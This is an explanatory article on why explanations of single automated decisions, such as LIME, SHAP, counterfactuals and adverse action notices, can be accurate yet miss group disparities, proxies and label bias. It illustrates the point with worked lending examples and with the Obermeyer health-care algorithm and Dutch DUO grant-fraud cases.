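# Why explanations of single decisions miss failures that only show up in aggregate

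## What are per-decision explanations, and what are they expected to reveal?

A per-decision explanation, also called a local explanation, is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, employers and hospitals score people with statistical models, many of which are too complex to understand by inspection. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain one output at a time, and in some fields the law requires firms to give reasons to people they turn down. Part of the appeal of such explanations is the hope that people who can see the reasons for decisions will notice when a system is biased or broken.

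However, some faults, called aggregate failures, belong to a set of decisions as a whole and may not be visible in any one of them. If a lender approves 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women, for example, no single application shows the gap. Researchers disagree about how far explanations of single decisions can reveal such failures.

### What one refused applicant might receive

Suppose a lender scores applications with a formula. The score starts at 20, gains one point for every $1,000 of yearly income, loses two points for every $1,000 of debt, and gains one point for every year at the current address. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 42. An applicant who earns $30,000, owes $12,000 and moved house a year ago scores 27, so the lender refuses the application. The average applicant earns $40,000, owes $8,000, has spent five years at one address and scores 49.

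A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each input feature a signed share of the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application and records the model's score for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those scores, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that an analyst can query. However, the weighted sum describes the model only near this applicant, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that even there the model may bend too sharply for any simple sum to fit.

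SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the gap between the average output and this applicant's output among the features. The calculation starts at 49, the best guess about an unknown applicant, and adds the applicant's real features one by one. Income moves the expected score from 49 to 39, debt moves it to 31, and time at the address moves it to 27. The attributions are −10, −8 and −4, which add up exactly to the gap of −22. When a model is a weighted sum and its features are independent, each attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average on that feature.

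In more complicated models the order matters. Imagine a model that takes off ten points only when an applicant has both a low income and a high debt, and suppose that both are rare. Whichever feature enters second then appears to cause the whole loss. SHAP averages over every possible order and gives each feature −5. The general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

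Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows when the model changes never gets a smaller attribution. The proof takes v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that analysts still have to choose v and that their choice affects the attributions.

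A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The refused applicant would learn that an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with the same two incomes, in pounds. Other changes would also have worked, such as cutting the debt to $4,500 or staying another 15 years at the address. To pick the nearest change, Wachter and colleagues divide each one by the feature's typical spread among applicants (its median absolute deviation). If the spreads are $10,000, $3,000 and three years, the income change has a length of 1.5, the debt change 2.5 and the address change 5, so the income change is the nearest.

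For a model without a simple formula, a program searches for an altered application x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises distance between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the real application x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Because d adds up absolute changes, the search tends to alter few features, which keeps the explanation short. The nearest change may still be one the applicant cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals.

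A refused borrower in the United States usually gets something plainer, an adverse action notice, in which the lender must state its principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. In *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

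The CFPB accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the largest shortfalls. For the lender above, these are 10 points for income, 8 for debt and 4 for time at the address, the same numbers that SHAP produces. Another accepted method compares the applicant with those who only just passed. If those people average $34,000 of income, $7,000 of debt and two years at the address, the shortfalls become 4, 10 and 1, and debt replaces income as the largest. Both lists accurately explain the same refusal, but they compare the applicant with different groups.

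If a language model handles the application, its explanation may be its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the written reasoning can shape the decision, whereas LIME and SHAP run after the model has produced its output. A loan officer can read the reasoning without training in statistics, but it does not measure what influenced the answer and may omit an influential factor.

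### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. One common method, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Global and local explanations of the same model can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature may matter greatly overall but hardly at all for one person, or the reverse.

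Global methods can hide problems too. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) describes the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as an analyst varies one feature. If raising the feature helps half the people and harms the other half by the same amount, the plot is flat. A global explanation also shows which features drive the model's output, not how outcomes are distributed, so an analyst could have one without knowing how many women the lender refused.

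### Measuring how groups fare

To find that out, someone has to count decisions by group, which requires group labels, meaning recorded or estimated data on which protected group each person belongs to. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the lender approves 60 men and 42 women. Of all the applicants, 70 men and 60 women would repay, and the lender approves 56 of those men and 39 of those women. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and A for the group.

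| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = group) | Men 60/100 = 0.60; women 42/100 = 0.42 |
| Adverse impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group | 0.42/0.60 = 0.70 |
| Statistical parity difference | Group's selection rate − comparison group's selection rate | 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18 |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A = group) | Men 56/70 = 0.80; women 39/60 = 0.65 |

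This lender fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice, because its adverse impact ratio is below 0.80. The groups may differ in how many members would repay, but the true positive rate accounts for this because it is calculated only from people who would. It is harder to obtain, because a lender seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. When repayment rates differ between groups, a lender cannot achieve equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable scores all at once, a result that Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

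The law draws a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, a lender might take five points off every woman's score. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The legal tests vary by statute and change over time. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that under a CFPB rule in effect since July 2026, the federal credit statute no longer supports disparate impact claims.

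Neutral practices often cause harm through a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic and can carry its influence into a decision. If members of one group rent more often and so move more often, their shorter time at each address will lower their scores, even though the lender's formula doesn't include group membership. Deleting the protected characteristic does not solve this problem. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) describes how removing it can increase the influence of the remaining proxies.

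A system that works well at first can later fail because of drift, which is change over time in its inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in its own behaviour. For a lender, the inputs change when younger people start to apply, the relation changes when a recession makes income a less reliable predictor of repayment, and the system's behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model.

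### The expectation under test

Many researchers expect explanations to expose problems in a model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list fairness and safety among the field's benefits because explanations can help uncover bias in a model's predictions and can reveal unsafe behaviour before or after deployment. Baker and Xiang go further and call explainability the foundation of every part of responsible AI, including fairness.

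Per-decision explanations are useful because outcome statistics show that a gap exists but not what produced it, and can miss unequal reasoning altogether. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other, a difference that only the explanations show.

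Explanations have also caught real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a single prediction showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. One explanation was enough to reveal the problem because the words were so obviously irrelevant, but measuring its extent required a count over the whole training set.

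Counterfactual explanations can also reveal bias when a model uses a protected characteristic directly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They then computed what changes to each student's data would bring the predicted grade to the average. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so a reader who saw only those would not have learned that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating an explanation that leaves race unchanged as proof that race played no part, and they expect large-scale statistics to be better for finding systematic bias.

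More recent evidence is also mixed. In tests on hate speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared how heavily each prediction relied on words about a protected group with a separate score for how unfair that prediction was. The two measures were correlated for the best explanation methods, so explanations can help identify biased predictions. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) is more sceptical. It reviewed 175 articles and found many of their claims vague. It also points out that a low attribution for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups, partly because LIME and SHAP ignore correlations between features. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A tool that fails this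 stricter standard could still be useful for finding bias.

How useful probably depends on the kind of failure. Group disparities, such as the gap between 60 and 42 percent, are the most studied.

Small systematic biases are harder to see. Suppose a model takes one point off the score of everyone in a group of 10,000 applicants. Most decisions stay the same, and one point would rarely rank among the principal reasons for a denial. But if the cutoff is 42 and 200 of the applicants would have scored exactly that, all 200 lose their loans.

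Detecting slow drift requires comparing decisions made months apart. An application may fail in December even though an identical one passed in January, and the December applicant has no reason to know about the earlier one.

Different firms can also refuse the same people. If five lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants independently, all five will refuse about three people in 10,000. If they all buy the same model and set the same pass mark, all five will refuse 2,000 in 10,000, even though each lender's refusal rate is still 20 percent.

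## How can every explanation be true while the system disadvantages a group?

A lender can explain every refusal accurately and still approve one group far less often than another, because explanations and approval rates depend on different facts. A local explanation depends on the model and one applicant's features. Some methods also need a reference population. SHAP, for example, starts from the model's average output over a pool of applicants. A group's approval rate depends on the model and on how common each set of features is within the group.

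Let f(x) be 1 if the model approves an applicant with features x, and 0 if it refuses. The selection rate of group g is then:

Σ f(x) × P(x given A = g)

The sum runs over every possible set of features, but an explanation of a single decision uses f, x and at most P(x), the distribution of features among all applicants. P(x) is a weighted average of the groups' separate distributions, and many different pairs of distributions have the same average. Knowing f and P(x) is therefore not enough to work out each group's selection rate.

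### Two towns with the same refusals

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least five years of credit history and uses no other information. It operates in two towns, each with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Every applicant has either eight years of history or three. In the first town, 600 people in group A and 420 in group B have eight years. In the second, 510 people in each group do.

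| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in group A | 600 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 |
| Approvals in group B | 420 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total refusals | 980 | 980 |
| Stated reason for each refusal | Length of credit history | Length of credit history |
| Counterfactual for each refusal | Two more years of history | Two more years of history |
| SHAP value of credit history for each refusal | −0.51 | −0.51 |
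| Decisions that change if the group label changes | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP values match because the lender approves 1,020 of 2,000 people in both towns, which makes the average output 0.51. A refused applicant's output is 0, and credit history is the only input, so SHAP assigns it the full difference of −0.51. LIME would also give matching results, apart from random variation, because it would query the same rule about the same kinds of applicants.

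If an analyst received all 980 explanations from each town with the names and group labels removed, the two files would be identical, and neither the analyst nor any program could tell which came from the town with the 0.70 ratio. Even if the analyst knew that each group had 1,000 applicants, group B could have received any number of the refusals, from none to all 980. If it had received all 980, the lender would have approved 1,000 people in group A and 20 in group B, a ratio of 0.02.

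The missing information is about the applicants, so publishing the lender's whole rule would not reveal it. A more accurate explanation method would not help either, because these explanations are already exact.

A natural check for discrimination is to change an applicant's group label and run the model again. The lender's rule does not use the label, so the change affects none of the 4,000 decisions. The check shows that the lender applies the same rule to both groups. However, it holds credit history fixed, and the groups in town 1 differ in credit history.

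*Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020) describes a more elaborate version of this check. An auditor builds a separate model of the lender's decisions, includes group membership among its inputs, and checks whether the attribution given to membership differs between groups. If it doesn't, the lender's model counts as "explicably fair", though the paper warns that this does not guarantee statistical fairness. In Town 1, for example, the auditor's model could predict every decision from credit history alone and give group membership an attribution of zero.

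The analyst could tell the towns apart by using each applicant's own group as the reference population. A refusal in town 1 would then score −0.60 in group A and −0.42 in group B, while every refusal in town 2 would still score −0.51. But calculating each group's average requires group labels, and an analyst with labels could just count the approvals in each group.

Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), found a similar pattern with more realistic data. They took records of mortgage applications in the Boston area, simulated which borrowers would default, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict default. They applied the same model to applicants from urban Suffolk County and from more rural areas. Predicted risks were very similar across racial groups in the rural areas but quite different in Suffolk County. Because the defaults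 were simulated, the result demonstrates the mechanism but is not evidence about actual lending in Boston.

### Proxies and mediators

Credit history acts as a proxy for group membership in town 1 but not in town 2, even though the lender uses it the same way in both. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes capacity, use and bottom-line impact. A feature has the capacity to be a proxy if it is associated with the protected characteristic. There is proxy use if the feature helps determine the decision, and bottom-line impact if the decisions end up associated with the characteristic. An explanation of a refusal in either town reveals the use, but capacity and impact are facts about the population, and they are present only in town 1. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers a cluster of related concerns, so people can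 agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the term applies.

Proxies are harder to recognise when many features together predict a protected characteristic. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used the Boston mortgage records to predict age and marital status, both protected by US credit law, from the other variables in each file. The predictions had an AUC of 0.84 for age, recorded as above or below the local median, and 0.9 for marital status. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one category above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Gillis also found that ordinary credit variables predicted race better than zip codes did, so someone who checked explanations for zip codes would be looking for the weaker proxy.

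When a customer complained to Goldman Sachs that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, the bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis's results for age and marital status show why this reply could not settle whether the bank's model discriminated, though they do not prove that it did.

When Gillis and Spiess removed race from the inputs of their simulated lender, much of the difference in predicted risk between groups remained. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

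In another experiment, they drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso regression to each. A lasso keeps only some of the available variables, in this case more than eighty. The chosen variables varied considerably from sample to sample, yet the distributions of predicted risk by group looked similar in the three samples they plotted. A variable that a model leaves out cannot appear in its explanations, so two of these models could give an applicant different explanations while treating the groups in much the same way. The reverse happens in the two towns, where identical explanations accompany very different group outcomes, so a list of reasons is an unreliable guide to disparity.

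A feature can also be a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from group membership to the decision. If employers discriminate against women, women earn less, and a lender that scores applicants on income passes the disadvantage on. An explanation that cites low income is true, but it leaves out the discrimination that lowered the income.

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, built a hiring simulation of this kind with 2,000 job seekers. Age and gender affected experience, and experience affected the chance of an interview. Age also affected that chance directly, raising it for one gender and lowering it for the other. When they trained a model on experience alone, its partial dependence plot could show only the effect of experience, because such plots cover only a model's explicit inputs. In the simulation, 63 percent of one gender applied for the job and 23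 percent of the other, a gap that explanations of decisions cannot show because people who never apply receive no decision. Hansen and Loftus studied plots and left SHAP and LIME to future work, but those methods also divide a model's output among its inputs.

Statistical comparisons can fail in the same way if analysts adjust for the mediator. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, which means refusing loans in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no racial gap, even though the lender discriminates through its choice of neighbourhoods. Likewise, an analyst in town 1 who compares only people with equal credit histories will find that the lender treats both groups identically.

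The five-year rule may still be justified. Gillis distinguishes two ways an input can carry a disadvantage. "Biased world" inputs accurately record an unequal situation, such as lower pay caused by discrimination at work. "Biased measurement" inputs inaccurately measure what the lender wants to know. For example, a credit score based on loan payments but not rent underrates people who have always paid their rent and never borrowed. In either case, the lender would cite a low credit score in the refusal letter. To tell whether the score is a fair measure, someone has to check how well it predicts repayment in each group.

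### Unequal errors and badly chosen targets

That check can reveal a problem even where approval rates are equal. Suppose that 600 applicants in each group in town 2 would repay a loan. In group A, 480 of them have eight years of credit history, but in group B only 360 do. The lender still approves 510 people in each group, as follows:

| Town 2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 480 | 360 |
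| Approved and would default | 30 | 150 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 120 | 240 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 370 | 250 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Credit history predicts repayment less accurately in group B, so the lender wrongly refuses twice as many people there. The adverse impact ratio is still 1.0 and every refusal still has the same explanation. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) argues that traditional fair-lending enforcement pays too little attention to such differences in predictive validity, and that this gap may do more harm as lenders adopt more advanced statistical methods.

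An explanation given on the day of the decision cannot contain this information, because nobody yet knows who will repay. Even later, the lender sees only whether approved borrowers repay, which Gillis discusses as the selective labels problem. In town 2, the lender would observe default rates of 6 percent in group A and 29 percent in group B, but it would not know that it had turned away 240 creditworthy people.

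The observed defaults could even suggest that the lender favours group B. A common method, the outcome test, compares how often approved applicants in each group succeed and treats a lower success rate as a sign of a more lenient standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains why this inference can be wrong. A lender might approve everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have about a 95 percent chance and most in another have about an 82 percent chance, the groups' repayment rates will differ even though the standard is the same. Analysts need later outcomes to study errors, but they can still misread them.

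The recorded outcome may be the wrong thing to predict. A parole board might want to know which prisoners will commit another crime, but as Tschantz notes, its records would show later convictions rather than offences, since some offenders escape detection and courts sometimes convict innocent people. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend in each of two groups, and that the courts reconvict 150 from group A and 240 from group B because the police watch group B more closely. A model trained on reconvictions will learn average risks of 15 percent and 24 percent. An explanation might correctly state that a prisoner's old neighbourhood raised the predicted risk, but that would be the risk of reconviction, not of reoffending.

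Comparing the model's predictions with later reconvictions would not expose this fault, because the model would appear accurate in both groups. An audit needs a better measure of actual offending, such as a survey that does not depend on arrests. A widely used health-care algorithm had the same kind of fault because it predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs.

### Explanations as legal evidence

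These limits matter in law because regulators and firms sometimes treat explanations as a safeguard against discrimination. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) points out that US regulations justify adverse action notices partly on this ground. It adds that post-hoc explainers, which are applied to a model after training, should help diagnose unfairness but often do not.

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compared the output of these methods with what European Union law requires a claimant to show in a discrimination case. The European concepts of direct and indirect discrimination roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. To show either, a claimant must identify a criterion and compare how a protected group and another group fared under it. An explanation such as "length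 of credit history" identifies the criterion but doesn't compare how the groups fared.

El-Sharif (2022), in a summary with the same title, also objects that post-hoc methods only approximate the model and that LIME's random sampling can make its explanations unstable. The article concludes that explanations are useful, especially during model design, but cannot show that a model does not discriminate or serve as the only guarantee of fair outcomes.

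The critique's point about the missing comparison holds even when explanations are accurate and stable. Researchers can reduce approximation errors and instability, and for simple models they can avoid both. The explanations in the two towns have neither problem, yet they still don't reveal the disparity.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may have conflicting interests. A lender that can choose between several accurate explanations has a reason to choose a convenient one. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* uses the word "fairwashing" for explanations that give the false impression that a model respects ethical values. The lender in town 1 could give that impression without dishonesty, by publishing all 980 explanations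 and observing that none mentions group membership.

Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Gillis argues that lawyers should judge machine-learning models by their outcomes instead of their inputs, by running a lender's model on a set of hypothetical borrowers and comparing the results across groups. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, think that inputs still deserve scrutiny. They propose a statistical test of whether an input systematically penalises members of a protected group who are qualified on a legitimate target. For the lender in town 2, the target is repayment, and the test would concern creditworthy people in group B who lack five years of history. Both proposals require data on groups.

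### What single explanations can establish

The two-town example proves that explanations without group labels are not enough to detect a disparity or rule one out. A single counterfactual can still reveal direct use of a protected characteristic, as when Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for black law students that changed their race.

An explanation can also reveal a reason that no one would defend, as when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". In a study that Baker and Xiang describe, LIME showed that models predicting juvenile reoffending based their decisions largely on static variables where these were available. Baker and Xiang interpret this as a sign that the models were learning to be biased. The explanations show what the models relied on, but they don't measure how much that reliance harmed a particular group.

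Finding that a model directly uses a protected characteristic does not show whether that use widens or narrows the disparity. In one of Gillis's simulated examples, price gaps between racial groups became smaller when the model could use race. This can happen when a feature such as a credit score means different things in different groups, and a model with group membership as an input can adjust for it. An explanation would show the use of race only in the model with the smaller gap.

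Outside knowledge can make an unlabelled explanation more informative. Gillis cites a Federal Reserve report which found that recent immigrants had lower credit scores than their repayment records implied. A reader who knows this and sees "credit score" given as the reason for one refusal after another has grounds to suspect that the lender is underrating immigrants, even though the explanations name only the criterion.

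Group labels add much more, because they would show the analyst in town 1 that 400 of the refusals fall in group A and 580 in group B. Lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses without asking applicants, a practice that *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) traces partly to a CFPB white paper. Once a count has revealed a gap, explanations may help to identify the inputs responsible, although most of the practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* instead reported removing one input at a time and retraining the model. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) applies the arithmetic behind SHAP to the gap itself, so that the features' shares add up to the difference between groups. Whether analysts can instead add up explanations of single decisions by group is a separate problem.

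Defenders of per-decision methods have a good reply: group measures cannot identify which decision was unfair. To equalise the approval rates in town 1, the lender would have to approve another 180 people in group B. The ratio of 0.70 doesn't show which of the 580 refused applicants those should be, and all 580 were treated the same as the 400 people in group A with three years of history. The ratio gives a refused applicant evidence about the rule, but it doesn't show that the lender made a mistake in her own case.

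Good group statistics can also coexist with bad individual decisions. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, tried to find such decisions by measuring how much a prediction would change if the protected characteristic changed slightly. To test the measure, they trained one model with a correction for group bias and one without, and called a prediction "unfair" if the two disagreed. On both datasets, one about income and one about reoffending, these predictions were on average more sensitive to the protected characteristic. One of the corrected models still made a cluster of highly sensitive predictions, which suggests that some individual unfairness survived the correction.

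The evidence is preliminary. Ngong and colleagues call their definition of "unfair" a crude approximation, and their measure was only modestly accurate at separating the two kinds of prediction. It also ignores correlated features, so it would detect no problem in town 1. Still, it is meant to detect something that a selection rate cannot reveal. Popoola and Sheppard similarly conclude that, in audits generally, neither a check on outcomes nor a check on explanations can replace the other.

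Suppose the lender in town 2 mixes up the files of two people in group B, and so refuses a woman with eight years of credit history and approves a man with three. The group's approval rate stays at 51 percent and the adverse impact ratio at 1.0. But the woman's explanation gives her credit history as three years, so she can ask the lender to correct it.

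## In which real cases did aggregate data show what individual files did not?

Disparities like the one in town 1 have occurred in real systems. In a US health-care programme and a Dutch fraud check, counts by group revealed unequal outcomes that no individual file could show. By contrast, in a dispute over a credit card, individual complaints suggested sex discrimination, but an analysis of the applicant data found nothing unlawful.

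### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to score patients and find those who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients scoring in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the extra care. The software did not use race.

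Each score predicted the patient's medical costs. Suppose a woman with five chronic illnesses rarely sees a doctor. An explanation of her low score would list few appointments, few prescriptions and low past bills. It would be correct, because those things predict low costs. Her doctor might notice that she was sicker than her score implied, but could not tell from her file whether this happened more often to Black patients than to White patients.

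Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients with separate measures of illness, such as diagnoses and test results. At the cutoff for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the software gave them lower scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, calls this label bias, the same fault as in the parole example. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with later bills would not have revealed the problem.

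Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without the gap. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients nearest the cutoff in both groups were equally ill. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. By their estimate, the bias had cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

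Changing what the model predicted reduced the bias. When the researchers trained a model to predict total costs, 14.1 percent of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When they trained one on the same inputs to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, the figure was 26.7 percent. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. The researchers and the manufacturer tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 percent.

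*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data partly address that concern, but they do not show whether other companies' products had the same fault.

A reader who asked what the score measured could have suspected a problem without any statistics, but would still have needed the comparison by race to learn how large the gap was. Feature attributions would not have prompted the reader to ask what the score measured, because they don't show whether the model was predicting the right thing.

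### Dutch checks for student-grant fraud

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it looked for students who claimed this grant while living at home. A formula gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, using only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO staff then worked down the list for each region and chose whom to investigate.

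For an 18-year-old on a vocational course who lives 800 metres from her parents, a complete explanation of her score would consist of her age, her type of education and that distance, because the formula had no other inputs. These reasons might even sound sensible, since someone registered so close to her parents could well be living with them. The explanation would not include her origin. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* reports that DUO did not collect that information during the checks because of data protection law.

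DUO's formula was simple enough to understand without an explanation tool. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the unequal treatment still went unnoticed for more than ten years.

The first public evidence was a rough count from June 2023, when DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the broadcaster NOS and the news website Investico had spoken to 32 lawyers who represented accused students. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97 percent involved students with ethnic minority roots. This was a strong reason to investigate, but the count covered only students whom DUO had accused, and those who hire lawyers may differ from other accused students.

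The consultancy PwC then studied the checks using migration statistics by postcode and could not be certain that DUO had treated similar cases the same way. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, but Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that investigators still had no hard figures on students' origins and had relied on surnames and estimates.

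Those figures arrived in May 2024. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, took DUO's records and counted students by their own and their parents' countries of birth. It released only group totals, which Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, analysed in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) (the title means "preventing bias"). Its figures for students who held the grant in February 2014 were as follows:

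| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to face a check. DUO selected about 3.2 percent of them for a check, compared with 0.5 percent of students of Dutch origin. They were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

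The statistics showed which criteria acted as proxies. At the lowest vocational levels, 63.3 percent of grant holders had a non-European background, compared with 13.2 percent at universities. This share was also much higher among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents than among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The age criterion, however, slightly narrowed the disparity, because the formula treated younger students as riskier and students with a non-European background were older on average. Explanations of individual scores would have included all three criteria without showing which ones widened the disparity.

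An explanation of the score would also have missed a disparity in how staff then selected students. Among students the formula rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the working instructions may have been responsible. For example, staff did not visit student houses, and NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that students with a migration background were less likely to live in one.

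In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, with a ratio of 0.9. One reason was that the formula put students in a separate "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, and many of these students were migrants. Yet staff were 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check. An audit that measured only the formula's high-risk ratio would have missed the disparity in who staff selected.

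Students could object when DUO found that they had misused their grant, and 85.2 percent of those who did so in 2014 had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so Algorithm Audit found no bias at this stage. But each objection was about whether one student had misused the grant, so even a fair hearing could not reveal that DUO had investigated some groups far more than others.

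The totals in the table imply that the visits found misuse in about 60 percent of the selected students with a non-European background and about 17 percent of the other selected students. Heavier checking explains why DUO caught more people in the first group, but not why a larger proportion of its checks found misuse. The groups may have misused the grant at different rates, or they may have been treated differently during the home visits. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits for bias, and DUO's random checks covered too few students to measure misuse by group.

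Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the disparity without data on origin. Their program starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which risk ratings vary most. For 2014, it produced three clusters, in which the formula had rated 3, 19 and 50 percent of students as high risk. The last cluster contained unusually many vocational students and students who lived near their parents. An estimated 41 percent of its students had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 percent in the others.

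This would have given an auditor a useful lead. However, the program sorted students by the same three characteristics as DUO's formula, so the clusters partly reproduce the formula. The connection with migration background still came from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point for human experts, who would have to decide whether a disparity amounts to discrimination.

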